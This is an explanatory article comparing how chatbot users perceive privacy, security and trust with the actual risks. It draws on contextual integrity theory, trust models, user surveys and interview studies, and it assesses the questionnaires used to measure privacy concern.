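# Privacy, security and trust in conversational AI: comparing what users perceive with the actual risk

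## What privacy, security and trust mean for a chatbot user

Conversational AI is software that people use by talking or typing in ordinary language. Its first widespread form was the voice assistant. Apple released Siri in 2011 and Amazon released Alexa in 2014, and people used both mostly for short spoken requests. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT came later and run on large language models, programs that have learned to produce text from huge amounts of existing text. They accept long messages on almost any subject, so people use them to discuss work documents, family quarrels and medical symptoms. The newest form is the agent, which also acts for its user, for example by sending email or buying things.

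The risks to users changed as conversational AI developed from voice assistants to chatbots and then agents. A voice assistant might accidentally record a conversation. A chatbot collects what people choose to tell it, which is often much more. An agent needs access to users' accounts, so an error or an attack can cause an unwanted payment as well as a data leak.

Users of all three have to judge where their words go, who could misuse them and how far to rely on the system, but they can check almost none of this. Researchers have mostly studied privacy and security separately from trust. Leschanowsky, Rech and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Privacy, Security, and Trust Perceptions in Conversational AI*, collected 100 papers on how users perceive privacy and security and 58 on how they perceive trust. Only three papers appeared in both searches. The two groups of researchers also define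 their terms differently, so this section starts with definitions.

### One health question and where it may go

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she has found a lump in her breast and that her mother had breast cancer at 41, and asks how soon she should see a doctor. Her phone sends the message over the internet to the computers of the provider, the company that runs the chatbot. The model produces a reply there, and the provider sends it back. The exchange may take ten seconds, but her message can remain stored for much longer.

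The provider may store the message with her account name and the time. If the chatbot has a memory, which carries facts from one conversation into later ones, the lump may come up again when she asks about travel insurance. The provider may add the message to the training text for its next model. Staff may read it to check the quality of the answers. Companies that rent out computers or sell advertising may also receive it. A court or a police force may demand it. A thief may copy it from the provider's systems or from her own unlocked phone. Some of this has happened with voice assistants. Leschanowsky and colleagues connect the growth of press coverage about voice assistants' privacy with the discoveries that Amazon had handed recordings to investigators and that workers were listening to customers' conversations. Which of these happen to a given message depends on the provider, the product,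 the settings and the country.

The theft belongs to security, which is the protection of data and systems against people who have no right to them. Most of the other possibilities belong to privacy, which concerns whether information flows appropriately. *User Privacy Harms and Risks in Conversational AI* (Gumusel, Zhou and Sanfilippo, 2024) makes a similar distinction and applies to chatbots a list of sixteen privacy harms that the legal scholar Daniel Solove published in 2006. One of the sixteen is "insecurity", a weakness that exposes personal data through a breach or leak. Two others, secondary use and exclusion, can happen without a break-in. Secondary use means that a company collects data for one purpose and then uses it for another, such as selling it. Exclusion means failing to tell people what happens to their data.

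A user can lose privacy even if the provider's security is perfect. The provider's own systems usually have to read a message to answer it, so encryption that keeps outsiders out does not stop the provider from telling an advertiser about the woman's lump. If it does, she has lost her privacy without any security failure. Poor security, however, nearly always threatens privacy too, because a thief is not an appropriate recipient of anyone's medical history. Users may not distinguish between the two. Leschanowsky and colleagues cite work suggesting that people combine privacy and security in their perception. If so, a padlock icon could calm a privacy worry that it does nothing to address.

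### Contextual integrity

Everything above depends on the word "appropriate". The most influential attempt to define it is contextual integrity, a theory by the information scientist Helen Nissenbaum. The theory holds that people keep their privacy when information about them flows in line with the norms of the setting in which they shared it. In an example from Bit by Bit's *Privacy*, many people would not mind if their doctor showed their records to another doctor, but would mind if the doctor sold those records to a marketing company. Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, used the theory to explain what is wrong with surveillance in public places, where many older accounts held that there was no privacy left to violate.

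Nissenbaum's *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019) describes any flow of information by five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle (the condition under which the information passes on). For the health question, the parameters are as follows.

| Parameter | Doctor to specialist | Woman to chatbot provider | Provider to advertiser |
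|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | Her doctor | The woman | The provider |
| Recipient | Another doctor | The company that runs the chatbot | An advertising firm |
| Subject | The woman and her mother | The woman and her mother | The woman and her mother |
| Information type | Symptom and family history | Symptom and family history | Symptom and family history |
| Transmission principle | In confidence, for treatment | Under terms of service that she accepted | For payment |

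Most people would judge the three columns very differently even though the information in them is identical, so the sensitivity of the data cannot alone determine whether sharing it is acceptable. Neither can consent, which in this theory is one of many transmission principles, such as confidentiality, payment and legal compulsion. Nissenbaum contrasts this theory with "notice and choice", neither of which the mother in the example had. Under that approach, which most websites take, a company has respected privacy if it told users about a practice and let them refuse, whatever the practice was.

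The five parameters are harder to apply to training. When a provider trains a model on the message, the same company still holds it, and the sender, subject and information type have not changed, but the use has. Nissenbaum reports that a collaborator, Anupam Datta, has urged adding a sixth parameter for use, and that she is increasingly persuaded. Chatbots seem to strengthen Datta's case.

Existing norms can be bad, so the theory also includes a way to judge them. An evaluator asks whose interests a flow of information serves, how it fits with values such as autonomy and freedom of speech, and whether it supports the purposes of the setting. In health care, patients who fear that their information will reach the wrong people may lie to their doctors or stay away, which endangers their own health and sometimes that of others. This is a reason to protect confidentiality regardless of any one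 patient's preferences. The same reasoning can also justify disclosure against a patient's wishes, as when a doctor reports a contagious disease to public health officials.

Critics say this leaves too much open. Diamantis (2025), in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, describes how the theory handles a new technology. The evaluator finds an older setting that resembles it and borrows the norms, as some scholars did when they compared search engines with public libraries. But a chatbot that someone asks about a lump has no obvious equivalent. Almost no onward flow is acceptable if it resembles a doctor, while much more is if it resembles a shop assistant. Diamantis predicts that in court this freedom would favour companies, which can pay for better arguments and make them in case after case. Nissenbaum had already conceded that many new practices have no good precedent, and holds that an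 evaluator can do without one by mapping the flow and then weighing interests, values and purposes. However, people will still weigh these differently.

The objection is serious for judges, but it matters less to someone who wants to know what users expect, who can ask them which flows they accept without deciding who is right. For this use, Nissenbaum cites some evidence from two large studies she carried out with Kirsten Martin, in which people rated short scenarios that varied the theory's five parameters. All five affected the ratings, and people interpreted descriptions differently when some parameters were left out, as they are in the question "Is your chat private?"

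### General worry and the judgement of one system

Privacy concern is a general, fairly stable worry about how personal information is handled, rather than about any one product. Perceived risk is a user's judgement of how likely a harm is from using a particular system and how bad it would be. Perceived security is the narrower judgement of how well that system keeps out people who have no right to its data or functions. All three are states of mind, whereas actual risk is the likelihood and severity of a harm as established by inspection, measurement or testing, which asking users cannot replace.

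Someone may dislike data collection in general and still consider one chatbot safe. Hannig, Trappen and colleagues (2025), in *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI*, surveyed 526 students and employees of a German university that offered its own chatbot, which ran on a ready-made language model behind an interface with the university's logo and colours. Of these, 116 regularly used both this chatbot and ChatGPT, and they trusted the university's chatbot more and saw it as more private. Because the same people rated both, a general tendency to worry cannot explain the difference, which must come from the two systems or from what users saw and believed about them.

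### What trust rests on

Most research on trust in machines borrows its definition from the study of organisations. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be "vulnerable to the actions of another party", in the expectation that the other party will do something important, whether or not one can monitor them. Applied to conversational AI, trust is a user's willingness to rely on a system, and be exposed to harm from it, in the expectation that it will behave well. Trustworthiness is the degree to which the system deserves that reliance, and depends mostly on the system rather than the user. Everyday speech and quite a lot of research fail to distinguish the two.

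Mayer and colleagues identify three grounds on which people trust someone. Ability is competence in the relevant matter. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit in it. Integrity is holding to principles that person finds acceptable. Someone can have some of these qualities without the others. In one of their examples, an employee considers telling a manager about a mistake. The manager is highly competent and known to be honest, but has no particular attachment to the employee, and so may use the information in whatever way helps the company most. A chatbot provider can be in the same position. It may run excellent software and keep every promise in its terms of service, and still use the health question for its own ends because the terms allow it.

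Trust also depends on the person who trusts, because people differ in their general propensity to trust. Mayer and colleagues expect this propensity to matter most before a person has any information about the other party, which is often the situation of a first-time chatbot user.

Mayer and colleagues wrote about relationships with a party who seems to act by choice, a description that doesn't fit software well. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) adapted the three grounds for trust to machines. Ability becomes performance, which is what the machine does and how reliably. Benevolence becomes purpose, which covers why its designers made it and whether people are using it as they intended. Integrity becomes process, which is how the machine works and whether its methods suit the situation. Lee and See placed confidentiality and discretion, terms used in earlier trust studies, under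 process. Most of what worries people about chatbots and privacy therefore falls under process and purpose, while the quality of the answers falls under performance.

Users who say they do not trust a chatbot may doubt its intentions or its competence. *A Need for Trust in Conversational Interface Research* (Edwards and Sanoubari, 2019) cites one study in which users of personal assistants meant the system's intentions when they talked about trust, since they did not know what data it collected or what happened to that data. In another study, trust meant belief in the system's competence. A single question about trust would group together users who mean different things. It also matters whom users are being asked to trust, because they may think highly of the software but poorly of the company.

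Observing whether people rely on a system is a poor substitute for asking whether they trust it. People sometimes rely on a system because they are short of time or everyone around them uses it, and sometimes they trust it but still do the task themselves because too much is at stake. The woman with the lump may type her question because the clinic is closed, whether or not she trusts the chatbot.

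### How users judge what they cannot see

*How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) presents the Trustworthiness Assessment Model, which describes how trustworthiness, a property of the system, connects to trust, a state of the user. The idea comes from psychological research on how people judge each other's character. We can't observe extraversion directly, so we infer it when someone talks a lot and wears bright colours. Similarly, AI users can't see the system's real properties, so they form a perception of them from cues. A cue is anything a user can see or hear and treats as evidence about the system, such as a logo, a warning, a friendly tone or a wrong answer.

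Perception comes out accurate only under four conditions, and each can fail separately. Take the question of whether the provider keeps the woman's message.

- The cue must be relevant, which means that it really does vary with the property in question. A stated deletion period is relevant if the provider keeps to it. The friendliness of the reply is not.
- It must be available. If the provider publishes nothing about storage, even a careful user has nothing to go on.
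- The user must detect it. Information behind a faint link at the foot of a settings page is available, and few will find it.
- The user must interpret it correctly and give it the right weight. Someone who reads that the company does not sell data, and concludes that no other company ever receives any, has found a good cue and drawn the wrong conclusion.

Human-likeness is a cue that can affect people's trust in a system without indicating what the system can do. Schlicker and colleagues cite evidence that people trust human-like systems more, and observe that a designer can make any system human-like, regardless of its abilities. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (2022) likewise treats relevance as a requirement for a good cue. It also distinguishes between cues that come from the model or its development, such as outputs and performance figures, and external cues that come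 through social, organisational or industry processes.

Outside cues, such as a certificate or a colleague's recommendation, save effort, since few users could audit a provider themselves. But they also introduce errors, because they rely on someone else's assessment, made by that person's own standards. That assessment can be careless, incomplete or dishonest. Schlicker and colleagues mention Volkswagen's fraudulent emissions data as an example of dishonesty.

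Standards also affect the other side of the comparison, because in the model a system's actual trustworthiness depends partly on what the user requires of it. Schlicker and colleagues imagine a program for detecting skin cancer that is right in 95 per cent of cases on light skin and 80 per cent on dark skin. If two patients, one with light skin and one with dark, both require 90 per cent accuracy, only the one with light skin should trust it. Similarly, if a provider keeps chats for 30 days, we can judge whether that is acceptable only once somebody has said how long is too long, and for which users.

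The model is a conceptual proposal assembled from earlier findings, and its paper does not test it as a whole. Hannig and colleagues used it to explain why users might trust the university's chatbot more, with the logo as a likely cue, but their survey cannot show that the logo was responsible. For privacy, they pointed to the system itself, which kept chat data out of model training and restricted access to internal networks. Users who saw the chatbot as more private may therefore have been right.

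Users may also find privacy especially hard to judge. Schlicker and colleagues report that lay people's judgements of a system seem to depend more on a few personal experiences than on results from large-scale tests. Users learn something about a chatbot's answers from experience because they sometimes catch a wrong one. They learn very little about how it handles their data, because nothing on the screen changes if the provider passes on the health question.

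### Overtrust and undertrust

Calibration is how closely users' perceptions match reality. Lee and See define it for trust as the match between a person's trust in a machine and what the machine can do, and later researchers have measured it in several ways. Hannig and colleagues extend the idea to privacy, as the match between how private users think a system is and the safeguards it actually has.

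Overtrust means trusting a system more than it deserves. One of Lee and See's examples is the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. In a chatbot example, Samsung employees unintentionally leaked sensitive company data through ChatGPT, which Hannig and colleagues attribute to false expectations of privacy.

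Undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust, means trusting a system less than it deserves. In their example, operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and so undermined the equipment's potential benefits. The harm is easy to overlook because it consists of things that do not happen. Suppose the woman uses a chatbot that deletes her messages and shares them with nobody, but she does not believe this and leaves out her mother's cancer. The answer she gets may be less urgent than it should be, and nobody is likely to report it as an incident.

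One person can make both errors about the same chatbot. Lee and See use the term functional specificity for how much a person distinguishes between the parts of a system when trusting it. When functional specificity is low, the person judges the whole system by a single impression. A user who has had ten good answers about blood pressure may conclude that the chatbot also keeps their data private, and one who has read about a data leak may stop trusting its arithmetic.

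## Asking users what they believe and fear

Comparing users' perceptions with the facts requires first asking users what they believe, because specialists are not good at guessing. A specialist drafting a questionnaire would ask about data breaches and model training. Some users believe a chatbot owes them the same confidentiality as a therapist, and a specialist might not think to ask about that.

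Researchers have looked for such beliefs in interviews, in forum posts, in surveys built on short scenarios and in population polls.

| Method | Size in the studies below | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 15 to 21 people | Beliefs that nobody thought to ask about, and the reasoning behind them | How common a belief is |
| Forum posts | 2.5 million posts | What people bring up unprompted, and how this changes over time | What people believe when they see no reason to post |
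| Scenario surveys | 300 people, 9,000 scenarios rated | Which details of a data flow change people's judgement of it | What people think really happens to their data |
| Population polls | About 2,000 to 5,000 people | How common an attitude is in a country | Anything outside the fixed answers |

Most of the surprising findings have come from interviews. For *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 US adults who used general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT for mental-health support, speaking to each for about 45 minutes. They left the word "privacy" out of the recruitment material to avoid attracting people who were unusually worried about it, and raised the subject only after asking about general attitudes. For *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023) had participants talk through specific conversations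 they had had with ChatGPT. They also asked whether privacy concerns had ever stopped participants from using ChatGPT for something they wanted to do, which usage logs could not show.

Interviews are a poor way to estimate how common a belief is, though. Seven of Kwesi and colleagues' 21 participants held the mistaken belief about legal protection described below. The participants were not a random sample of users, and even if they had been, the true share could plausibly lie anywhere between about 15 and 57 per cent. The researchers stopped hearing new themes after 17 interviews, which is some evidence that they had found the main beliefs among people like their participants, but does not show how many users hold each one.

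Forum posts can show how users' concerns change over time, which interviewing each person once cannot. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes an analysis by Ali, Arunasalam and Farrukh of 2.5 million posts from r/ChatGPT, a Reddit forum. Its members worried about the collection and sharing of their personal data, and became more alert to privacy after reported security incidents and the release of features with questionable effects on privacy. But a forum mostly attracts people with something to say, and someone who is unworried because they wrongly believe the law protects their chats has little reason to post.

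### How users think answers are produced

Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, watched 20 students at King's College London use Copilot, the chatbot in Microsoft's Edge browser. The students thought aloud as they looked up the health benefits and drawbacks of a cooking ingredient and planned a day out. They most often pictured Copilot as a search engine that summarises what it finds. They widely agreed that it picks its material by popularity, but meant different things by this: the top search results, the pages with the most clicks, the claim that appears in the most sources, or answers that earlier users had liked.

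Zhang and colleagues also found that some people thought ChatGPT worked like a search engine. *Beyond PII* (2025), which reviews this research, counts that belief as an error. It would be nearly right about Copilot, which searches Bing and uses a language model to write an answer from the results. A researcher therefore can't judge whether the belief is correct without specifying the product.

The belief that a chatbot works like a search engine also matters for privacy, because a person who holds it may assume that the system uses their words only to look something up. Zhang and colleagues' participants did not understand memorisation, in which a model stores pieces of its training text and can later reproduce them.

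The students in Seymour and colleagues' study knew that chatbots make things up and said they would check anything important. In practice, a link beside the answer often reassured them enough that they didn't open it. One student who did open a link, after asking about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme, landed on a training site about how to talk to people in distress, where "thyme" was part of a mnemonic. The link raised some doubt, but the student still found Copilot's list of drawbacks plausible. This is a good reason to observe people as well as interview them, since interviews make it hard to tell who always checks from who checks only when something looks odd. However, the sample is narrow. Seventeen of the 20 students were women, their average age was 25, and students may give citations more weight than most people do.

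When asked about their data, the students were mostly unconcerned, except about advertising. One student had asked Copilot for halal restaurants, and realised only when the interviewer brought up privacy that her request had revealed something about her religion.

### Who can read the chats, and what deletion does

Kwesi and colleagues interviewed 21 people about their use of chatbots. Seventeen had only vague ideas of how a company might store or use what they typed, and 13 never read privacy policies. Thirteen worried that their chats would reach employers, insurers or other third parties, while five worried about hacking or breaches. The more common fear in this group was that the company would pass information on, which is a privacy problem that better security would not fix.

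Vague ideas are hard to score. One participant thought that everything goes into a big database and that the system is constantly learning, which is too imprecise to be true or false. A questionnaire that forces this person to answer "yes" or "no" will record a belief they do not really hold.

Users have more definite beliefs about the controls that providers offer. *Hoovered up as a data point* (Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues, 2025) surveyed UK users of chatbots built on large language models. According to *Beyond PII*, the survey found that people made little use of the privacy controls, and that many had mistaken expectations about what happens when they opt out of model training or delete data. Opting out concerns future use of the text, while deletion concerns whether the company still has it, so a user can do one and believe they have done both.

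Chiu and Foote (2026) found doubts about deletion among 15 users of companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner. One participant assumed that there was a delete button but that the company kept a copy anyway. Whether this is true depends on the provider. Users who undertrust a delete button that works may not bother to use it.

These companion users also judged the chatbot and the company behind it differently. Several considered the companion safer than a human friend because it has no link to their social circle and can't gossip. They were much less sure about the company. Chiu and Foote use a distinction by the communication researcher Philipp Masur between horizontal privacy, which concerns other people, and vertical privacy, which concerns companies and governments. A companion app blurs this distinction because the same system is both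 confidant and data collector. If a survey asked "Do you trust Replika with your secrets?", it would be unclear whether users were answering about the chatbot or the company.

Several participants were more afraid of the company losing their conversations than of it collecting too much, because the relationship consisted of those conversations. A questionnaire about exposure alone would miss this fear. It would also miss that one participant decided what to share based on her belief that a photo of her face would identify her but nobody could trace typed text back to her.

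### Whether the law protects health chats

Kwesi and colleagues found that seven of their 21 participants mistakenly believed HIPAA covered their conversations. This US law requires health care providers and certain businesses working for them to protect patients' information, but it doesn't apply to most companies that offer general-purpose chatbots. If the woman with the lump lived in the United States, HIPAA would protect what she told her doctor about her mother's cancer, but generally not the same sentence typed into a chatbot.

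The participants held this belief for different reasons. One had always signed a confidentiality document with her therapists and assumed that the terms she clicked to accept for ChatGPT contained something similar. Another reasoned that a chatbot with so much research in its database should also have the laws and procedures. Kwesi and colleagues think that people took the chatbots' apparent empathy as a sign of professional accountability. The remedy would differ in each case. Clearer terms might correct the first participant's assumption, but would do little for someone who never opens them.

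A third participant said he would "definitely" expect chatbots to follow the same laws, since the information is just as sensitive wherever he shares it. He could mean that the law already requires this or that it should. An interviewer can ask which he means, but a poll that used the word "expect" would count both as the same answer, even though only the first can be a factual error.

### Which uses of their chats people accept

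For judgements of what is acceptable, the most detailed evidence comes from Tran and colleagues, who built their survey on contextual integrity. They recruited 300 adults in the United States who used ChatGPT at least monthly. Each person read 30 short scenarios in which somebody received their ChatGPT conversations. A computer filled in seven details at random:

- who received the chats, for example a hospital, an insurance company or a big technology company
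- where the recipient was based (the United States, the European Union or China)
- the purpose, such as training AI models, fighting terrorism or personalising advertising
- which conversations the recipient got
- whether anyone had asked the user's consent in advance, only informed them, or told them nothing
- whether the chats were anonymised
- whether software had removed personally identifying information

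People rated how appropriate each use was and how much it would concern them, on scales from 0 to 100 with 50 as neutral. The details varied at random, so the researchers could estimate the effect of each one separately. Their statistical model allowed for some people giving higher ratings overall.

| Scenario | Appropriateness (0 to 100) |
|---|---|
| Consent in advance, anonymised, identifying information removed | 41.4 |
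| User informed but not asked | 0.4 lower, which could be chance |
| User not informed | 4.2 lower |
| Chats not anonymised | 1.4 lower |
| Identifying information left in | 2.0 lower |

The starting score of 41.4 is for a hospital in the United States that receives all of a user's chats in order to improve people's experience with AI. Without the three safeguards, the estimate falls to 33.8. On average, people did not accept this flow even with all three safeguards, which only made them object a little less. The table also shows that people rated being informed almost the same as being asked, so they may have minded the secrecy rather than the lack of consent that the paper emphasizes.

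The recipient, the purpose, the type of conversation and the country made no detectable difference. This is surprising because Nissenbaum's earlier studies with Kirsten Martin found that details such as the type of information, the recipient and the use did affect people's judgements. Tran and colleagues suggest that people may object to any sharing of chatbot data, whoever gets it. Or participants may have been skimming. In a pilot, the researchers made people spend at least five seconds on each scenario, a paragraph of more than fifty words, but dropped the rule because it made the survey noticeably longer and participants liked it less. If a five-second minimum slowed people down, some of them cannot have been reading closely. I would not conclude from this survey that users see no difference between a hospital and an advertiser receiving their data.

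The survey also asked people directly to sort 14 kinds of personal information by sensitivity, and 82 per cent called chatbot conversations "sensitive" or "highly sensitive". That share was higher than for emails and social media posts, lower than for texts and phone calls, and about the same as for browsing history. Of the three options, 60 per cent chose the middle one, "sensitive", and only about a fifth chose "highly sensitive". Nearly half said they had discussed health with ChatGPT.

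The survey also asked what people would let a chatbot access in return for more personalised answers, or for a premium subscription worth $200 a month.

| Access to | For personalised answers | For the $200 subscription |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot history | 62.9 | 61.1 |
| Search history | 34.9 | 36.8 |
| Device | 21.4 | 26.7 |
| Email | 16.6 | 24.7 |

Again, 50 is neutral, so on average people were willing to share their chat history and nothing else. Tran and colleagues go too far in concluding that $200 in value is not enough to buy an agent unrestricted access to someone's data. Almost three-quarters of the sample used a free ChatGPT account and only 2 per cent paid for the most expensive plan, so the subscription was probably worth much less than its price to most of them. The offer was also hypothetical. The order of the rows is more informative than the dollar figure, because people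 were least willing to give access to their email and devices, which many agents need.

### What the population polls add

None of these studies can show how common a worry is in a whole country. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) is the best recent source for that. It reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, with a margin of error of 1.6 percentage points. Of those surveyed, 71 per cent expected the increased use of AI to make their personal information less secure, and 3 per cent expected it to make their information more secure.

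Of the same adults, 51 per cent did not use chatbots. Pew Research Center's *Why don't people use chatbots?* (2026) reports how these non-users responded to five possible reasons for not using them.

| Reason | Major | Minor | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not interested | 60% | 23% | 83% |
| Concerned about how their personal information will be used | 54% | 24% | 79% |
| Don't trust chatbots to give accurate information | 45% | 30% | 76% |
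| Don't know how to use them | 29% | 26% | 55% |
| Think others will judge them | 3% | 11% | 14% |

Respondents cited privacy and accuracy at similar rates, although these are separate beliefs with separate remedies. The figures do not prove that privacy concerns stop people from using chatbots. Respondents could name several reasons, and someone with no interest in chatbots could easily agree that privacy is also a concern.

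Unlike the two Pew publications, DuckDuckGo's *The AI Privacy Problem* (2026) tests what people know. The survey of nearly 2,000 US adults, published in August, found that 53 per cent did not know, or were not sure, that most chatbots train on conversations by default. Only 25 per cent knew that courts and law enforcement can subpoena chats, and 43 per cent knew none of the six facts it asked about. Among AI users, 32 per cent said they had told a chatbot something they kept from people such as close friends, parents or doctors.

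DuckDuckGo has a commercial interest in these results because it runs an AI chat service, which it promotes as a private alternative and links to in the announcement. I see no reason to think the figures are false, but this interest may have affected the choice of questions. The questions about access by courts and employers concern real privacy risks of ordinary chatbots. Such questions can identify people who think chatbots are safer than they are, but not people who wrongly believe, for example, that their provider sells every conversation. The survey could therefore detect overtrust but hardly any undertrust.

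### How wording and sampling change the figures

The same people can appear very worried or only moderately worried about privacy, depending on the question. Tran and colleagues' participants gave an average of 88.7 out of 100 to the statement that privacy is important, 74.9 to the statement that online companies collect too much personal information, and 63.6 to having privacy concerns about their own conversations with ChatGPT. They appeared less worried the more closely a question concerned something they used. The first figure measures how much they value privacy in general, so a designer can learn little from it about any one product.

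The reported figure depends just as much on which answers are counted and which group the percentage is based on. A newspaper could correctly report from the Pew Research Center table that 54 per cent of non-users have a major concern about their personal information, or that 79 per cent have at least some concern. It could also correctly report those same answers as about 28 and 40 per cent of all adults.

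DuckDuckGo's figure of 53 per cent has a different problem, because it combines people who did not know with people who were not sure. Those who were not sure might have guessed right. Asking people whether they know a fact also tells them the fact, and some will say yes out of embarrassment. A true-or-false question with a separate "don't know" option would distinguish people who don't know from people who are mistaken. Being mistaken is more dangerous, since people who know that they don't know may be careful.

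Even a simple count of users depends on the wording of the question. Pew Research Center's figure for chatbot use rose from 33 per cent in 2024 to 49 per cent in 2026, but *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026) notes that the earlier survey asked whether people had "ever used" one, and asked only those who had heard of chatbots. Someone who tried ChatGPT once and gave up would have counted as a user in 2024 and might not in 2026. The real growth may therefore be larger than 16 points, but nobody can tell how much larger from these two figures.

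Survey results also depend on who answers. *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) cites evidence that users of conversational AI have fewer privacy concerns than non-users. A survey of current users leaves out people whose worries stopped them from starting. That sample may suit a team improving an existing product, but it is the wrong one for predicting how a new group of people will react. Comparing users with non-users also means accounting for age. Among Americans, 66 per cent of those under 30 use chatbots, against 23 per cent of those aged 65 and over, so a gap in concern between users and non-users may partly reflect age.

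Even a careful poll can miss the most private people. Pew recruits its panel by post from random addresses and weights the answers to match the population on age, education and other traits. But the response rate in Gottfried and colleagues' survey was only 3 per cent, counting refusals and dropouts at every stage. Weighting cannot fully correct for people's reluctance to tell strangers about themselves, which is close to what a privacy survey is meant to measure.

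### Ten beliefs worded for checking

Tran and colleagues asked people whether their chats with bots like ChatGPT "will stay private", and the average answer was 40 out of 100. This is a useful measure of mood, but nobody could tell whether 40 is too high or too low, because the statement doesn't specify private from whom or for how long. A statement is checkable if it specifies who does what with which data, and by when if time matters.

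The ten items below turn the beliefs in this section into statements of that kind. Before using them, a researcher would replace "the company" and "the chatbot" with real names and specify the type of account, the country and the date. Some are reassuring if true and others are alarming, so a person who always suspects the worst will not get them all right. Each item needs the answer options "true", "false" and "don't know".

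| | Statement for the user | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unless I change a setting, the company uses my chats to train its models. | Default settings and terms of service |
| 2 | If I turn training off today, the company will also leave my earlier chats out of future training. | Terms of service, or a written answer from the company |
| 3 | Thirty days after I delete a chat, the company no longer has a copy. | Retention rules, and an audit if there is one |
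| 4 | Some of the company's staff or contractors can read my chats. | Terms of service and internal access rules |
| 5 | A court can order the company to hand over my chats. | The law and past cases |
| 6 | The health privacy law that binds my doctor also binds this company. | HIPAA, or its local equivalent |
| 7 | If I use my work account, my employer can read my chats. | The employer's contract and administrator settings |
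| 8 | The company uses what I write to choose the advertisements I see. | Terms of service, and tests with fresh accounts |
| 9 | The chatbot searches the web before it answers a question like this one. | Product documentation, or a record of the session |
| 10 | At least nine in ten links in its answers lead to a page that supports the sentence beside them. | A check of a random sample of links |

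## Choosing a questionnaire and checking that it works

Each of the ten statements above has a right answer, so a researcher can mark them separately. Questions about trust and worry have no right answer, and people can interpret the same question differently. Researchers therefore usually measure trust and worry with a scale, a set of questionnaire items whose answers they combine into one score. A useful scale is reliable, meaning that its items or results are consistent, and valid, meaning that it measures the concept it is named after. A scale can be reliable without being valid. For example, five questions about how friendly a chatbot sounds would give a very consistent score but measure trust poorly.

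### How researchers measured perceptions up to 2023

The systematic review by Leschanowsky and colleagues documents common practice well. Its search ended in mid-2023, so most of its evidence comes from voice assistants. Of the papers on privacy and security, 76 per cent dealt with voice systems and 16 per cent with text, and the review includes only one study of ChatGPT. People may feel differently about voice assistants than about chatbots, but the review's criticisms of questionnaires apply to surveys of either.

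Some researchers have been criticised for relying on a single question, as Joy, Kotevska and Al-Masri (2022) did to measure concern about data privacy. With only one question, nobody can check whether a person's answers are consistent, and anyone who misreads it gets a wrong score. These problems matter less for a narrow question of fact, such as whether the company's staff can read chats.

Other researchers shortened established scales. Uysal, Alavi and Bezençon (2022) used one of the four parts of a well-known privacy scale, and Cho and colleagues (2020) used three items from a scale of thirteen. Using one complete part is easier to defend, as long as the conclusions cover only what that part measures. Picking out a few items in effect creates a new scale, which needs its own tests.

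The review also found papers that never defined what they were measuring. Furini and colleagues (2020), for example, asked people how important privacy was to them without defining the word. Jameel and Karem (2022) defined trust as how safe a mobile payment is and how little it harms privacy, which most researchers would call perceived security and perceived privacy risk. A reader who sees only that "trust" predicted use could easily misunderstand the finding.

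Leschanowsky and colleagues then scored how thoroughly researchers had checked their scales, leaving out single questions.

| Check | What a good result means | Privacy and security papers | Trust papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal consistency | People answer items on the same concept similarly | 76% | 45% |
| Convergent validity | Items on the same concept mostly reflect that concept, not noise | 63% | 27% |
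| Discriminant validity | Items on different concepts really do measure different things | 63% | 27% |

These percentages are average scores for carrying out a check, not the share of scales that passed. For example, a paper earned half a point for each of two measures of internal consistency, and a quarter of the trust papers reported only one. All the final results that papers reported were within the usual limits, partly because some researchers had found and fixed problems. Others may have left out bad results. An independent test of a scale is therefore more convincing than a test by its designers.

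### Scales for privacy concern

Concern for Information Privacy (CFIP, 1996) measures worry about four things that organisations do with personal information: collecting it, using it for unauthorised purposes, letting the wrong people see it, and keeping it with errors. A typical item measures whether it usually bothers respondents when companies ask for personal information. Internet Users' Information Privacy Concerns (IUIPC, 2004) adapts many of the same questions to companies online. Its ten items cover collection, control over one's information, and awareness of what companies do with it. Gross (2023), in *Towards Valid and Reliable Privacy Concern Scales*, describes IUIPC as one of the most widely used scales of its kind.

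IUIPC did badly in an independent test. In *Validity and Reliability of the Scale Internet Users' Information Privacy Concern (IUIPC)*, Groß (2020) gave the questionnaire to three separate samples of 205, 379 and 433 people. The division into three topics held up, but the items on control and awareness did not fit together well enough. Groß removed one item from each of these two groups, and the eight-item version, IUIPC-8, performed better.

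Two scales of privacy concern can also measure rather different things. Groß cites a correlation of only 0.246, where 1 would be perfect, between IUIPC and the concern part of another scale, Online Privacy Concern. Squaring that figure gives the share of variation they have in common, about 6 per cent. In Online Privacy Concern, people rate how concerned they are about each of many concrete risks, while IUIPC is more about what is fair between companies and consumers. Someone can hold firm views on consumers' rights without worrying much. IUIPC's items also use the word "privacy", which may prompt people to answer as they think they should.

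Neither CFIP nor IUIPC is suitable for judging a particular chatbot. Privacy concern is a fairly stable trait, so users' scores might not change even if the provider halved the time it keeps their messages. Leschanowsky and colleagues recommend measuring perceived privacy risk instead. The labels in published work don't reliably distinguish the two. For example, Hannig and colleagues headed their questions "privacy concerns", but one of them was whether using the chatbot "exposes me to privacy risks", which is perceived risk.

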